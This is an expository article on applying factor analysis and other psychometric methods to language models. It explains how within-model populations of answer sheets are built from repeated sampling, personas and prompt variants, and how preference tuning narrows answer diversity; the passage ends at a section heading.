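# Building Within-Model Populations from Prompt Variants, Personas and Repeated Sampling

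## Questionnaires, factor analysis and how a language model answers

A within-model population is a set of answer sheets, all from one language model, that researchers analyse as if each sheet came from a different respondent. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it will fill in a personality questionnaire or an exam if someone types one in. Since the early 2020s, psychologists and computer scientists have given such models many questionnaires written for people and argued about whether the scores mean anything. When the respondents are human, researchers usually check a questionnaire with factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few unobserved variables behind the answers to many questions. Researchers build within-model populations because factor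 analysis needs many respondents and a model looks like only one.

### Items, keys and the table of answers

Most personality questionnaires consist of rating items, which are short statements with an ordered set of responses. There are often five responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", scored from 1 to 5. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of how conversation history affects such tests, used the items "Love to daydream" and "Do not like poetry" to measure openness. Someone high in openness should agree with the first and disagree with the second. The poetry item is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level of the trait, so on a five-point scale the researcher has to change an answer of x to 6 − x before adding up the scores. Questionnaire writers mix the two keyings partly because of acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless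 of their content. On a balanced scale, which has equal numbers of each keying, a respondent who agrees with everything scores in the middle instead of at the top.

The scale score is the average of the keyed answers to all items for one trait. A respondent who gives 5 to daydreaming and 2 to poetry has keyed answers of 5 and 4 and a score of 4.5.

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave a 60-item questionnaire to British volunteers and kept 365 of them, which makes a table of 365 rows by 60 columns. A respondent's scale score can be calculated from a single row, but a correlation between two items is calculated from all the rows, because it measures whether people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the other.

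Two sets of personality traits are common in this work. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. HEXACO has six traits, of which only honesty-humility has no close counterpart in the Big Five. Psychologists found both sets by collecting everyday words for personality, having many people rate themselves or their acquaintances on them, and using factor analysis to see which ratings rose and fell together. Both sets therefore summarise how people differ from one another.

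### The factor model

Take one respondent's answers to p items, each expressed as a deviation from that item's average, and stack them in a column x. The factor model is

x = Λη + ε

Here η holds the respondent's position on a small number of factors, the unobserved variables. Λ is a table of loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor, and each loading gives the strength with which an item depends on a factor. What remains is ε, which mixes whatever is peculiar to an item with plain noise. The model assumes that the ε of one item has no correlation with the factors or with the ε of any other item. If you multiply x by its own transpose and average over respondents, the cross terms drop out, and the covariances among the items become

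Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

where Φ holds the variances and covariances of the factors and Θ is a diagonal table of the leftover variances. Since Θ has nothing off its diagonal, any covariance between two different items has to come through the factors. That is the substantive claim, and data can contradict it.

Suppose three items depend on one factor with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and every variable has variance 1. The correlation between two items is then the product of their loadings: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Each item's leftover variance is 1 minus its squared loading, which gives 0.36, 0.51 and 0.64. In practice the researcher sees only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. That is easy here, because 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of the first item's loading, 0.8.

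Three correlations determine three loadings exactly, so a one-factor model of three items nearly always fits perfectly, and that fit is no evidence for the factor. A fourth item adds one unknown loading and three new correlations. If its loading were 0.5, the model would require it to correlate at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the first three items. If the third and fourth items instead correlate at 0.60, perhaps because they are nearly the same sentence, no single factor can reproduce all six correlations.

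Exploratory factor analysis looks for factors without fixing them in advance, and the analyst must then make a contested decision about how many to keep. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a stated structure (for example, that these ten items load only on extraversion) and tests how closely the implied Σ matches the observed one. Even when the match is good, two items may share a cause unrelated to the trait in the questionnaire's title. Peereboom and colleagues point out that a common factor makes a measurement model more plausible without showing which phenomenon it represents.

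### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

Researchers often stop short of factor analysis and report internal consistency, the extent to which the items on a scale go together. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardized form, which *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* sets out alongside the one-factor model, it depends on two numbers only, the count of items k and their average correlation r̄:

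α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

For the three items above, r̄ is 0.487 and alpha is 0.74, a little over the conventional threshold of 0.7. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that does not come from random error. Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus random error, and under its assumptions alpha is a lower bound on reliability (Sijtsma and Pfadt, 2021, *Part II*).

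The formula uses only the average correlation between items, so it ignores the pattern of the correlations. Three unrelated traits with ten items each, where items correlate at 0.5 within a trait and at zero across traits, give r̄ = 0.155 and an alpha of 0.85. Adding items also raises alpha. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* repeats a calculation by Cortina in which a scale with three independent dimensions and item correlations of 0.30 goes from an alpha of 0.28 with six items to 0.64 with eighteen. Zakariya (2022), in *Cronbach’s alpha in mathematics education research*, warns against reading a high alpha as proof that a scale measures a single construct.

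A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Tavakol and Dennick (2011) note in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* that a scale can be reliable without being valid. Any consistent influence on the answers raises alpha, including a habit of giving the flattering response.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in the second half of 2023. Alpha exceeded 0.8 for each trait and 0.93 for all 100 items pooled, although those items cover five different traits. Yet GPT-4's trait scores moved by an average of 1.2 human standard deviations when each prompt contained 20 items instead of one. So a high alpha does not show that the items measure a single trait, or that a model's scores stay the same when the prompt format changes. This matters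 because alphas above 0.8 are common for models on closed-choice personality tests, according to the review *Large language model psychometrics* by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025).

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores depend on the whole of the context, meaning the text so far, prompt included. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With z_i for the score of token i and T for a setting called temperature, the formula, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains at length, is

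p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model has just read a rating item and its scores for the tokens "1" to "5" are −2, 0, 1, 2 and 0, with negligible probability on all other tokens. At temperature 1, the probabilities of the five answers are about 0.01, 0.08, 0.22, 0.60 and 0.08.

| Temperature | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
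| 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

A program can then take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Greedy decoding gives "4" at every temperature. Random drawing at temperature 1 gives "4" about six times in ten. Some researchers skip the drawing and read the probabilities directly, when the company that runs the model makes them available.

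Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which in theory makes answers fully repeatable, but commercial services fall short of that in practice. Sandhan and colleagues ran a 120-item questionnaire three times on GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature 0, with each item presented separately, and got three identical answers on only 87% of the items. Researchers also cannot always set the temperature. A user on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, posted an error message indicating that the model accepted only the default value of 1. This is thin evidence about one company's interface, but researchers who rely on varying the temperature should check for such limits. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probabilities for "1" to "5" also depend on reasoning text that it sampled at random.

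### Fresh contexts and shared contexts

The researcher also chooses whether to give each item a fresh context or to put all items into one conversation or prompt. A fresh context contains only the instructions and that item, whereas a shared context at item 30 also contains the 29 earlier items and usually the answers to them.

Researchers more often ask each question in a fresh context. *SCBO* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways of running surveys with language models, calls one question per prompt the prevailing paradigm, and *MindShift* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is to keep answers from influencing one another. However, each prompt then has to repeat the background information. On World Values Survey questions, *SCBO* reports an average of 491 tokens of background for each prediction, against 71 for the question itself.

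Whether items are asked together or separately affects the scores. In Salecha's result above, the same items drew more flattering answers together than alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a similar effect in newer models, including GPT-5, that rated one business plan on ten criteria. For many criteria, the ratings differed significantly between ten separate prompts and one joint form, though these models were judging a text, not describing themselves. The order of items in a shared context can matter too. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Google's Gemini answered a media-use survey as 1,144 invented Koreans. Changing the question order moved four of the estimated rates by more than 2.8 percentage points, the largest gap between any two passes in the fixed order. But Salecha and colleagues found that shuffling made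 little difference to their Big Five scores, so order effects seem to depend on the model and the questionnaire.

Besides shifting averages, asking each item in a fresh context can remove the correlations that factor analysis relies on. Suppose a researcher asks item 1 a hundred times and item 2 a hundred times, always in a fresh context and with the same prompt. The 17th answer to item 1 has no connection to the 17th answer to item 2, so putting them in the same row is arbitrary. Apart from chance, the two columns will have zero correlation, however similar the items are.

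A shared context connects the answers in a way the factor model does not allow for. The model computes each answer from a text that includes the earlier ones, so a "5" on item 3 can directly raise the probability of a "5" on item 4, with no common factor behind both. Sandhan and colleagues varied the temperature between 0.5 and 1.5 and found that GPT-3.5-Turbo gave identical answers across runs on 41% of items in fresh contexts and 72% in a shared one. They attribute such gains in consistency to earlier answers serving as examples for later ones. This consistency may be useful in a chatbot, but anyone estimating loadings has to ask how much of the covariance between items comes from the model imitating its own earlier answers.

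### From one row to many

Giving a model a questionnaire once produces one row of data, with a scale score for each trait. Many studies have compared these scores with human averages. One row isn't enough to calculate correlations between traits, because the scores have to vary across rows. Repeating the questionnaire and averaging the results gives steadier scores but still only one row per model. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* did this, measuring each model 20 times.

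One remedy is to use many models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and treated each model as one row of data. Fifty rows are few for questionnaires of this length. When a questionnaire had at least as many items as there were models with complete answers, they used principal component analysis, a simpler way of summarising covariance, instead of factor analysis. Their results also describe how models differ from one another, so they don't show whether anything like extraversion organises the answers of one particular model. To study that, researchers need more rows from that model.

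Researchers can build a population of answer sheets from a single model in several ways. One is repeated sampling, which means asking the same prompt many times with random token choice switched on. Peereboom and colleagues requested 401 answer sheets this way from each of three GPT models, with 102 items from two questionnaires in a single prompt. Researchers can also write prompt variants, which reword or reformat the prompt while trying to keep its meaning, or supply personas, which describe a character for the model to answer as. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) combined prompt variants and personas by crossing 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with differently worded instructions. It reused each combination across all items and questionnaires so that the combination's answers would form one row of data.

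The remaining way is to go back to training. Retraining the model with a different seed, the random number that fixes its initial weights or the order of its data, produces a new model from the same recipe. Copies saved at different points in one training run, called checkpoints, can also serve as rows. Both methods require access that outsiders do not have for commercial models. Plisiecki and colleagues mention checkpoints only as material for future experiments on open models.

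## Choosing what the population is a sample of

Factor analysis describes the differences among the rows of a data table, and those differences depend on how the rows were made. Rows from repeated sampling differ only in which tokens the model sampled, whereas rows from personas differ in the character the model is playing. Factor analysis will produce loadings from either table, so the researcher has to decide what a row represents before generating the data.

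### One respondent or many

Peereboom and colleagues treat this as a question about the unit of measurement, namely whether a language model is like an individual or like a population. A model learns a distribution from text by countless people and answers a prompt by sampling from it. One could regard it as an approximation of all those writers, so that each answer sheet comes from a new person, or as a single "average" person who fills in the form again each time. They add that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual. For their study they assumed that a model is a population, which let them compare 401 sheets from each GPT model with those of their human volunteers.

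The assumption matters most when the human factors fail to appear, as happened in Peereboom and colleagues' data. If the model is a population, its rows ought to differ in the ways that people differ, and a missing factor counts against the idea that the questionnaire measures the same traits in the model. If the model is one person, the 401 sheets should be compared with those of a human who took the questionnaire 401 times. If that person's honesty never changed, her answers to the ten honesty items would vary only through slips of attention, and a slip on one item would not predict a slip on another. Factor analysis would find no honesty factor in her sheets because her honesty is so stable. The missing factors are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for their suggestion that the traits may not exist in language models at all.

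One way to decide whether each row of data is a separate respondent is to ask whether the researcher can question that respondent again. Volunteer 17 can return next week, and if the questionnaire measures something lasting, her new answers will resemble her old ones more than they resemble volunteer 18's. In a repeated-sampling study, running the same prompt again gives another draw from the same distribution, which is no more likely to resemble row 17 than row 18. By this test, the rows are repeated measurements of one respondent, the model. A persona counts as a separate respondent, because the researcher can supply the same description again.

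Some cases are hard to classify. When answers share a context, the earlier ones may push the later ones towards a consistent character, so a row could acquire an identity that lasts as long as its context. Peereboom and colleagues also drew a separate temperature between 0 and 1 for each sheet, so their rows differ in a setting as well as by chance. A researcher could reuse a temperature of 0.37, but few would consider that setting a person.

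### Between-model and within-model covariance

The same ambiguity arises when a study tests several models several times each and pools the results. Write each score as the average of the model that produced it plus a deviation from that average. Within any model the deviations average zero, so the cross terms cancel and the covariances of the pooled table split in two:

Σ_total = Σ_B + Σ_W

Σ_B holds the covariances among the models' averages. Σ_W holds the covariances among the deviations, averaged over models.

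In an invented example, five models take two tasks many times each, and their mean scores are (20, 25), (35, 40), (50, 50), (65, 70) and (80, 85). Across models, the mean scores on the two tasks correlate at about 0.996. Within each model, however, scores on each task have a standard deviation of 5, and scores on the two tasks correlate at −0.5, perhaps because long answers help on one task and hurt on the other.

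| | Variance, task 1 | Variance, task 2 | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between models | 450 | 454 | 450 | 0.996 |
| Within models | 25 | 25 | −12.5 | −0.5 |
| Pooled | 475 | 479 | 437.5 | 0.92 |

An analyst who saw only the pooled correlation of 0.92 would conclude that the two tasks draw on one ability, which is wrong for all five models. If the within-model correlation were +0.5 instead, the pooled correlation would be 0.97. The within-model correlation has little effect on the pooled one because about 95% of the variance lies between models.

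Neither part determines the other. If the second-task averages were assigned in the opposite order, so that the weakest model on task 1 got 85 and the strongest got 25, the between-model correlation would become −0.996, but nothing within any model would change. Σ_W is an average over models, so it also doesn't show whether two tasks are positively related in some models and negatively related in others.

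Real questionnaire data seem to have a similar imbalance. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and English. Profiles from the same model were much more similar than profiles from different models. A factor analysis of the pooled data would mostly describe how the nine models differ.

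### What psychologists learned from studying one person

Psychologists faced the same choice when studying people. In the early 1950s Raymond Cattell used what he called the P-technique, which tests one person on many occasions and treats each occasion as a row of the data. The factors then describe which of that person's answers rise and fall together over time. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that the usual study, which tests many people once, supports causal claims about differences between people but not about any one person.

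Their example is Einstein taking an intelligence test. A factor model can support the claim that he scored higher than John because he is more intelligent, which is a comparison between two people. It can't support the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers, because a cause has to vary along with its effect, and the standard model treats each person's position on the factor as a constant. Intelligence also isn't a step in the process he uses to complete the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the item, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13.

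Weinberger objected to this argument in 2015, saying that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within the subject. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015) that the objection shows how strong the assumptions behind these models are. Whoever is right about causes, a model that fits a group's data need not describe the group's members. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which each simulated person had their own factor structure, with one factor for one person and two for the next. A model with one or two factors fitted the group's data excellently even when most members had some other structure.

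They sort psychological constructs accordingly. Mood or arousal might be locally homogeneous, meaning that each person varies over time along the same dimension on which people differ from each other. Distress might be locally heterogeneous, with a single dimension in some people and several in others. A perfectly stable trait is locally irrelevant because it explains differences between people but no variation within any of them. They found it embarrassing that psychologists could not say with confidence where personality or intelligence belongs.

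The general condition for moving from group to individual comes from physics. A process is ergodic if the pattern across many individuals at one time matches the pattern within one individual over a long time. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Molenaar, whose paper on the subject dates from 2004, appears to have been the first to link the concept to this problem in psychology. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, state two conditions:

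- Homogeneity: the same process describes every individual and the group.
- Stationarity: the mean and variance of that process stay the same over time.

Taken strictly, this also requires every individual to have the same long-run average, but people with lasting traits have different averages. A researcher who only wants to apply the group's loadings to individuals needs only that each individual's covariances have the form ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ with the group's Λ, while Φ and Θ may differ.

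Everyday cases break even this weaker condition. In an example Fisher and colleagues borrow, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they are more practised, but any given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. To see how common such mismatches are, they reanalysed six datasets with repeated measurements, mostly of mood. In one, 78 people answered questions on their phones four times a day for 30 days. They treated each round of answers as a cross-section of the group and compared these cross-sections with each individual's series. Averages agreed to some degree, but the individual series had two to four times as much variance as the cross-sections. *Person, Population, Mechanism* singles out an example in which fear and avoidance correlated positively in every comparison between people, but were unrelated within some individuals and negatively correlated within a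 few.

*Statistics is not measurement* takes the more sweeping position that ergodicity fails for anything that varies, changes and develops, so differences between people are uninformative about change within a person. A language model is an odd case for this argument because its weights do not change between calls and every fresh context starts from the same state. Stationarity is therefore almost guaranteed as long as the company does not replace the model, but whether homogeneity holds is an open question.

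Models have another advantage as subjects because their memory of a question can be cleared. Borsboom and colleagues argue that it is impossible to test whether a person's answer probabilities follow the group's model, because the person would have to answer the same item repeatedly and forget it each time. A model can do this if each question is asked in a fresh context. But its traits stay fixed under a single prompt, so repeated answers do not show which items vary together. To see that, researchers have to vary the model's traits by rewording the prompt, assigning a persona or changing the training, and the method they choose determines what the rows of data are a sample of. The factor model does not guarantee that personas shift a model along the same dimensions on which models differ from one another, so this needs to be checked.

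### What comparisons between models have found

Most factor analyses of ability in language models use one row per model, and they usually find that scores on different tests correlate positively. Psychologists call a single factor that accounts for much of this pattern a general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found one in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, along with a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) quotes the general factor's share of the variance in that study as around 66%. Among people the share is usually 40 to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above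 0.76.

The number of factors is less settled than these two results suggest. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) preferred three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) for 29 older models on 27 tasks, but the fit was poor with so few models.

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard, many of them slight variations on one another, and removed near-duplicates by clustering and by comparing names. Their results barely changed between samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which suggests that duplicates had little effect, but the models are still not independent draws. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on the last, so early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Developers also train on overlapping text and aim at known benchmarks.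 On four benchmarks, the leading component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group has only four models, so the fall is only weak evidence that the general factor depends partly on when the models were released.

Even a well-established general factor across models would not show how abilities relate to each other within any one model. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, tended to score higher on the general factor. But a given model has one size, one training set and one release date, so these cannot make its scores on two tests rise and fall together from one prompt to the next. If something else does, a study with one row per model will not detect it. General factors among examinees simulated by a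 single model also need their own evidence.

The clearest case with self-report is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 rating-scale items gave five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then replaced each model's runs with its average on each item and repeated the analysis on the resulting 25-row table. The factors were almost unchanged, and all five had a Tucker's congruence of at least 0.990 with the originals. Tucker's congruence, the usual measure of similarity between factors, is the cosine of the angle between two columns of loadings, where 1 means the same pattern and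 0.95 is treated as equivalent.

The design made that outcome likely. Contreras presented each item in a fresh conversation, so within any one model, answers to different items could covary only by chance. All the structure therefore had to come from differences between the models. The five factors describe how 25 models differ in their self-descriptions, and the study could not have shown whether any one model's answers vary along the same factors.

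Twenty-five rows are also very few for 240 columns. Because the confirmatory fit was poor, Contreras relies on replication, but the congruence for verbosity drops to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings correlated with the models' self-reports at 0.09 on average. So even as a description of differences between models, the factors reflect the models' self-reports much more than their behavior.

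The table below applies the same reasoning to each kind of row. The last column gives the strongest conclusion a factor could support if the analysis went well.

| What differs between rows | Population the rows sample | Claim a factor could support |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens drawn (repeated sampling) | Answer sheets this model could produce from one prompt at one temperature | Which of the model's answers vary together when only chance changes |
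| Prompt variant | Wordings that the researcher counts as equivalent | Which items react alike to a change of wording |
| Persona | Characters that the researcher's list or generator can supply | How the model combines traits when it plays characters |
| Stated skill level (simulated examinee) | Skill levels that the researcher wrote into the prompt | How the model portrays stronger and weaker test-takers |
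| Training seed | Models that one training recipe could have produced | How models from that recipe differ through chance in training |
| Checkpoint | Moments in one training run | Which answers or abilities change together during training |
| Model | Models that existed at some date and that someone chose to test | How those models differ from one another |

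## Repeated sampling and the variation that preference tuning removes

Repeated sampling is the easiest way to get more rows out of one model, because the researcher only has to send the same prompt again. It has two problems for factor analysis. Answers from separate fresh contexts cannot covary unless something else differs between the rows, and the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant removes much of the variation between samples.

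### Independent draws have no covariance

When every item has a fresh context and the instructions and temperature stay the same, the model's answer probabilities for a given item are the same on every call, and the program draws each answer separately. The probability of any pair of answers is then the product of their separate probabilities, so E[x₁x₂] = E[x₁]E[x₂] and

Cov(x₁, x₂) = E[x₁x₂] − E[x₁]E[x₂] = 0

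Five probabilities for each item describe this population completely, so it doesn't matter how the answers are joined into rows.

In a table of 400 rows and 60 items, the observed correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and roughly 90 of the 1,770 item pairs will pass a 5% significance test by chance. Cronbach's alpha will be close to zero for every scale because it depends on differences between rows, and these rows differ only by chance. A model with an alpha this low can still be consistent in the everyday sense, for example by answering "4" or "5" to every extraversion item on nearly every call.

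To get covariance, the researcher needs either rows that differ in some setting or answers that influence one another. Let S stand for the setting, which could be a temperature, a wording or a persona. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of two items into a part within settings and a part between settings:

Cov(x₁, x₂) = E[Cov(x₁, x₂ | S)] + Cov(E[x₁ | S], E[x₂ | S])

When each answer comes from its own fresh context, the within-setting part of the covariance between two items is zero. The between-setting part is the covariance of the two items' averages across settings, and it can still be large.

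### Covariance from a temperature setting

Suppose half the rows use a temperature that lowers one item's mean by 0.4 and another's by 0.6. The between-setting covariance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06. If both items have a variance of 0.6, this covariance gives a correlation of 0.10. Even at this low correlation, 60 items that all correlate equally have an alpha of 0.87.

Temperature does move item averages. The item in the earlier table, whose most probable answer was "4", has a mean of 3.87 at temperature 0.5, 3.66 at temperature 1 and 3.44 at temperature 2. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of the five answers, which would average 3 if equally likely, so item averages tend to move towards the middle of the scale. If the model leans towards disagreeing with a reverse-keyed statement, the raw average rises and the keyed average falls. After keying, changes in temperature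 therefore make all the items on which the model leans towards the same end of the trait rise and fall together, producing a factor that looks like a real trait.

Peereboom and colleagues gave each answer sheet its own temperature, which could have caused some of the covariance in their data. If a company updated its model halfway through data collection, the effect would be similar, and the researcher might never learn of the update.

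### Covariance from a shared context

When the items share a context, the within-setting part is no longer zero. The resulting correlations depend on how the model uses its earlier answers. If each answer depends only on the one before it, and neighbouring items correlate at 0.6, then items two apart correlate at 0.36 and items three apart at 0.22. A single factor cannot produce this pattern. With one factor, the correlation of items 1 and 2 times that of items 3 and 4 must equal the correlation of items 1 and 3 times that of items 2 and 4, because both are the product of the same four loadings. Here the two products are 0.36 and 0.13.

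Suppose the model gives a high or low first answer by chance and then keeps to it, with some noise, for the rest of the questionnaire. The later items will all correlate about equally and a one-factor model will fit very well, so good fit cannot rule out carry-over.

The layout of the prompts can determine how many factors appear. If a researcher puts each of five ten-item scales in its own context, only items from the same scale covary through carry-over. The analysis then finds five factors that match the five scales, whether or not the model has any traits. *SCBO* recommends something close to this layout for surveys, grouping related questions into one prompt, partly because people's answers to related questions are correlated. That is sensible for predicting each answer efficiently, but a bad idea for finding out which items go together.

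In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) tested how far correlation structure depends on question order. GPT-4o filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as American and Chinese-American personas, and Yuan computed a correlation matrix from each run's answers. Randomising the order degraded the Big Five scores by 21%. The correlation matrices lost 42% when the runs had mismatched orders, but with a shared order they recovered to 84%, above the 76% for the trait scores. Yuan concludes that the correlations depend on question order and are not intrinsic to the persona.

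The study covers one model and two personas, and its matrices describe single runs, whereas factor analysis uses correlations across rows. Still, it gives researchers a reason not to treat loadings as real just because they recur when the questions are always asked in the same order. A different order might give different loadings.

The largest order effect in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* was on the estimated share of people using short-form content, which rose from 33.4% in the fixed order to 60.1% when each persona got its own random order. Up to 32% of the personas changed their answer to a question under randomisation, against up to 14% between two passes in the fixed order. Giving each row its own random order keeps any one order from shaping the loadings, but it doesn't remove carry-over. The carry-over is spread across all pairs of items, where it can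 look like a general factor.

### Why tuning concentrates the answers

A chat model starts as a pretrained base model, which only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers. Preference tuning then trains it to give answers that people prefer, or that a reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings, scores highly. Two common preference-tuning methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

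The usual objective adds up the reward and subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. The distribution that maximises it is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability for answer y and r(y) is the reward. Suppose that the starting model gives "4" a probability of 0.60, that the reward for "4" is 1 higher than for any other answer, and that β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the odds of "4" by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.92. With β at 0.25, the probability is 0.99.

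A modest preference can thus become a nearly fixed answer. The reward model also gives each answer a single score, so disagreement among the raters is lost. If 60% of them like one answer better, that answer gets the higher score, and the tuned model may give it far more than 60% of the time. Actual training never reaches this optimum exactly. Supervised fine-tuning can also narrow the answers if the examples come from too few sources.

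### How much variation tuned models keep

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared models after supervised fine-tuning with models after RLHF. RLHF helped models handle new kinds of input but made their output much less diverse. In slides on this work, Kirk and Mediratta distinguish diversity among several outputs for one input from diversity across different inputs, and RLHF lowered both. Because diversity also fell across inputs, new wordings or personas may not restore the variation.

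Most such studies measure the variety of written text, but answering a rating item takes only one token. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a workshop paper, separated the diversity of a model's next-token probabilities from the diversity of its finished texts and found that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. Findings about essays may therefore not apply to questionnaires.

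Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, located the loss more precisely. They used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released copies from every stage of training. The "Think" line learned to reason in writing before answering, the "Instruct" line learned to answer directly, and the "RL-Zero" models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They tested 13 models with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, drawing 16 outputs per prompt. They measured diversity as the average distance between numerical representations of the outputs' meanings.

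| Line | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

Both fully tuned lines lost the most diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues think the drop was steep in the Think models because their fine-tuning examples came from only two other models. Turning off the written reasoning did not restore the diversity. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so the percentages apply to sampling at 0.6.

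Some of this loss is an improvement, because part of the narrowing on maths and coding tasks comes from wrong answers disappearing. Personality items have no wrong answers, so a loss of variety on questionnaires can't be justified this way. The Think models lost the most, 78% and 79%, on a set of questions about contested values and on a test of common misconceptions. The variety of words held steady or increased while the variety of meanings shrank, so a researcher who skims the outputs may overestimate the variation.

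The best-known evidence that a model's responses resemble each other is more disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and drew 50 responses to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to one request exceeded 0.8, while unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated responses are too easy a comparison. Even when two responses answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but nobody collected human responses for comparison.

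Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the models concentrate on a favourite answer. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. The other comparisons were a long tail of rarer ideas, though most came from five models that offered several metaphors at once.

Survey questions are closer to a personality test, and the results for them mostly agree. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether each call to a model is an independent draw from a persona's distribution of answers. They found that tuned models instead collapse to a single output. Tuned models did worse than their base models in every family they could compare, and the gap grew at each stage of tuning.

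*SimBench* (2025) compared base and tuned models by total variation distance, which is 0 when the simulated and human answer distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap. Its regression estimates that, compared with questions on which people agree completely, questions that split people evenly have a distance about 0.25 lower for base models and about 0.10 higher for tuned ones. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers for each version of several short descriptions of people, and the tuned models' answers had a smaller standard deviation than those of human respondents. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), 85% of a model's answers about walking were "a few times a week", while people's answers were spread across the scale.

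### Repeating the same persona

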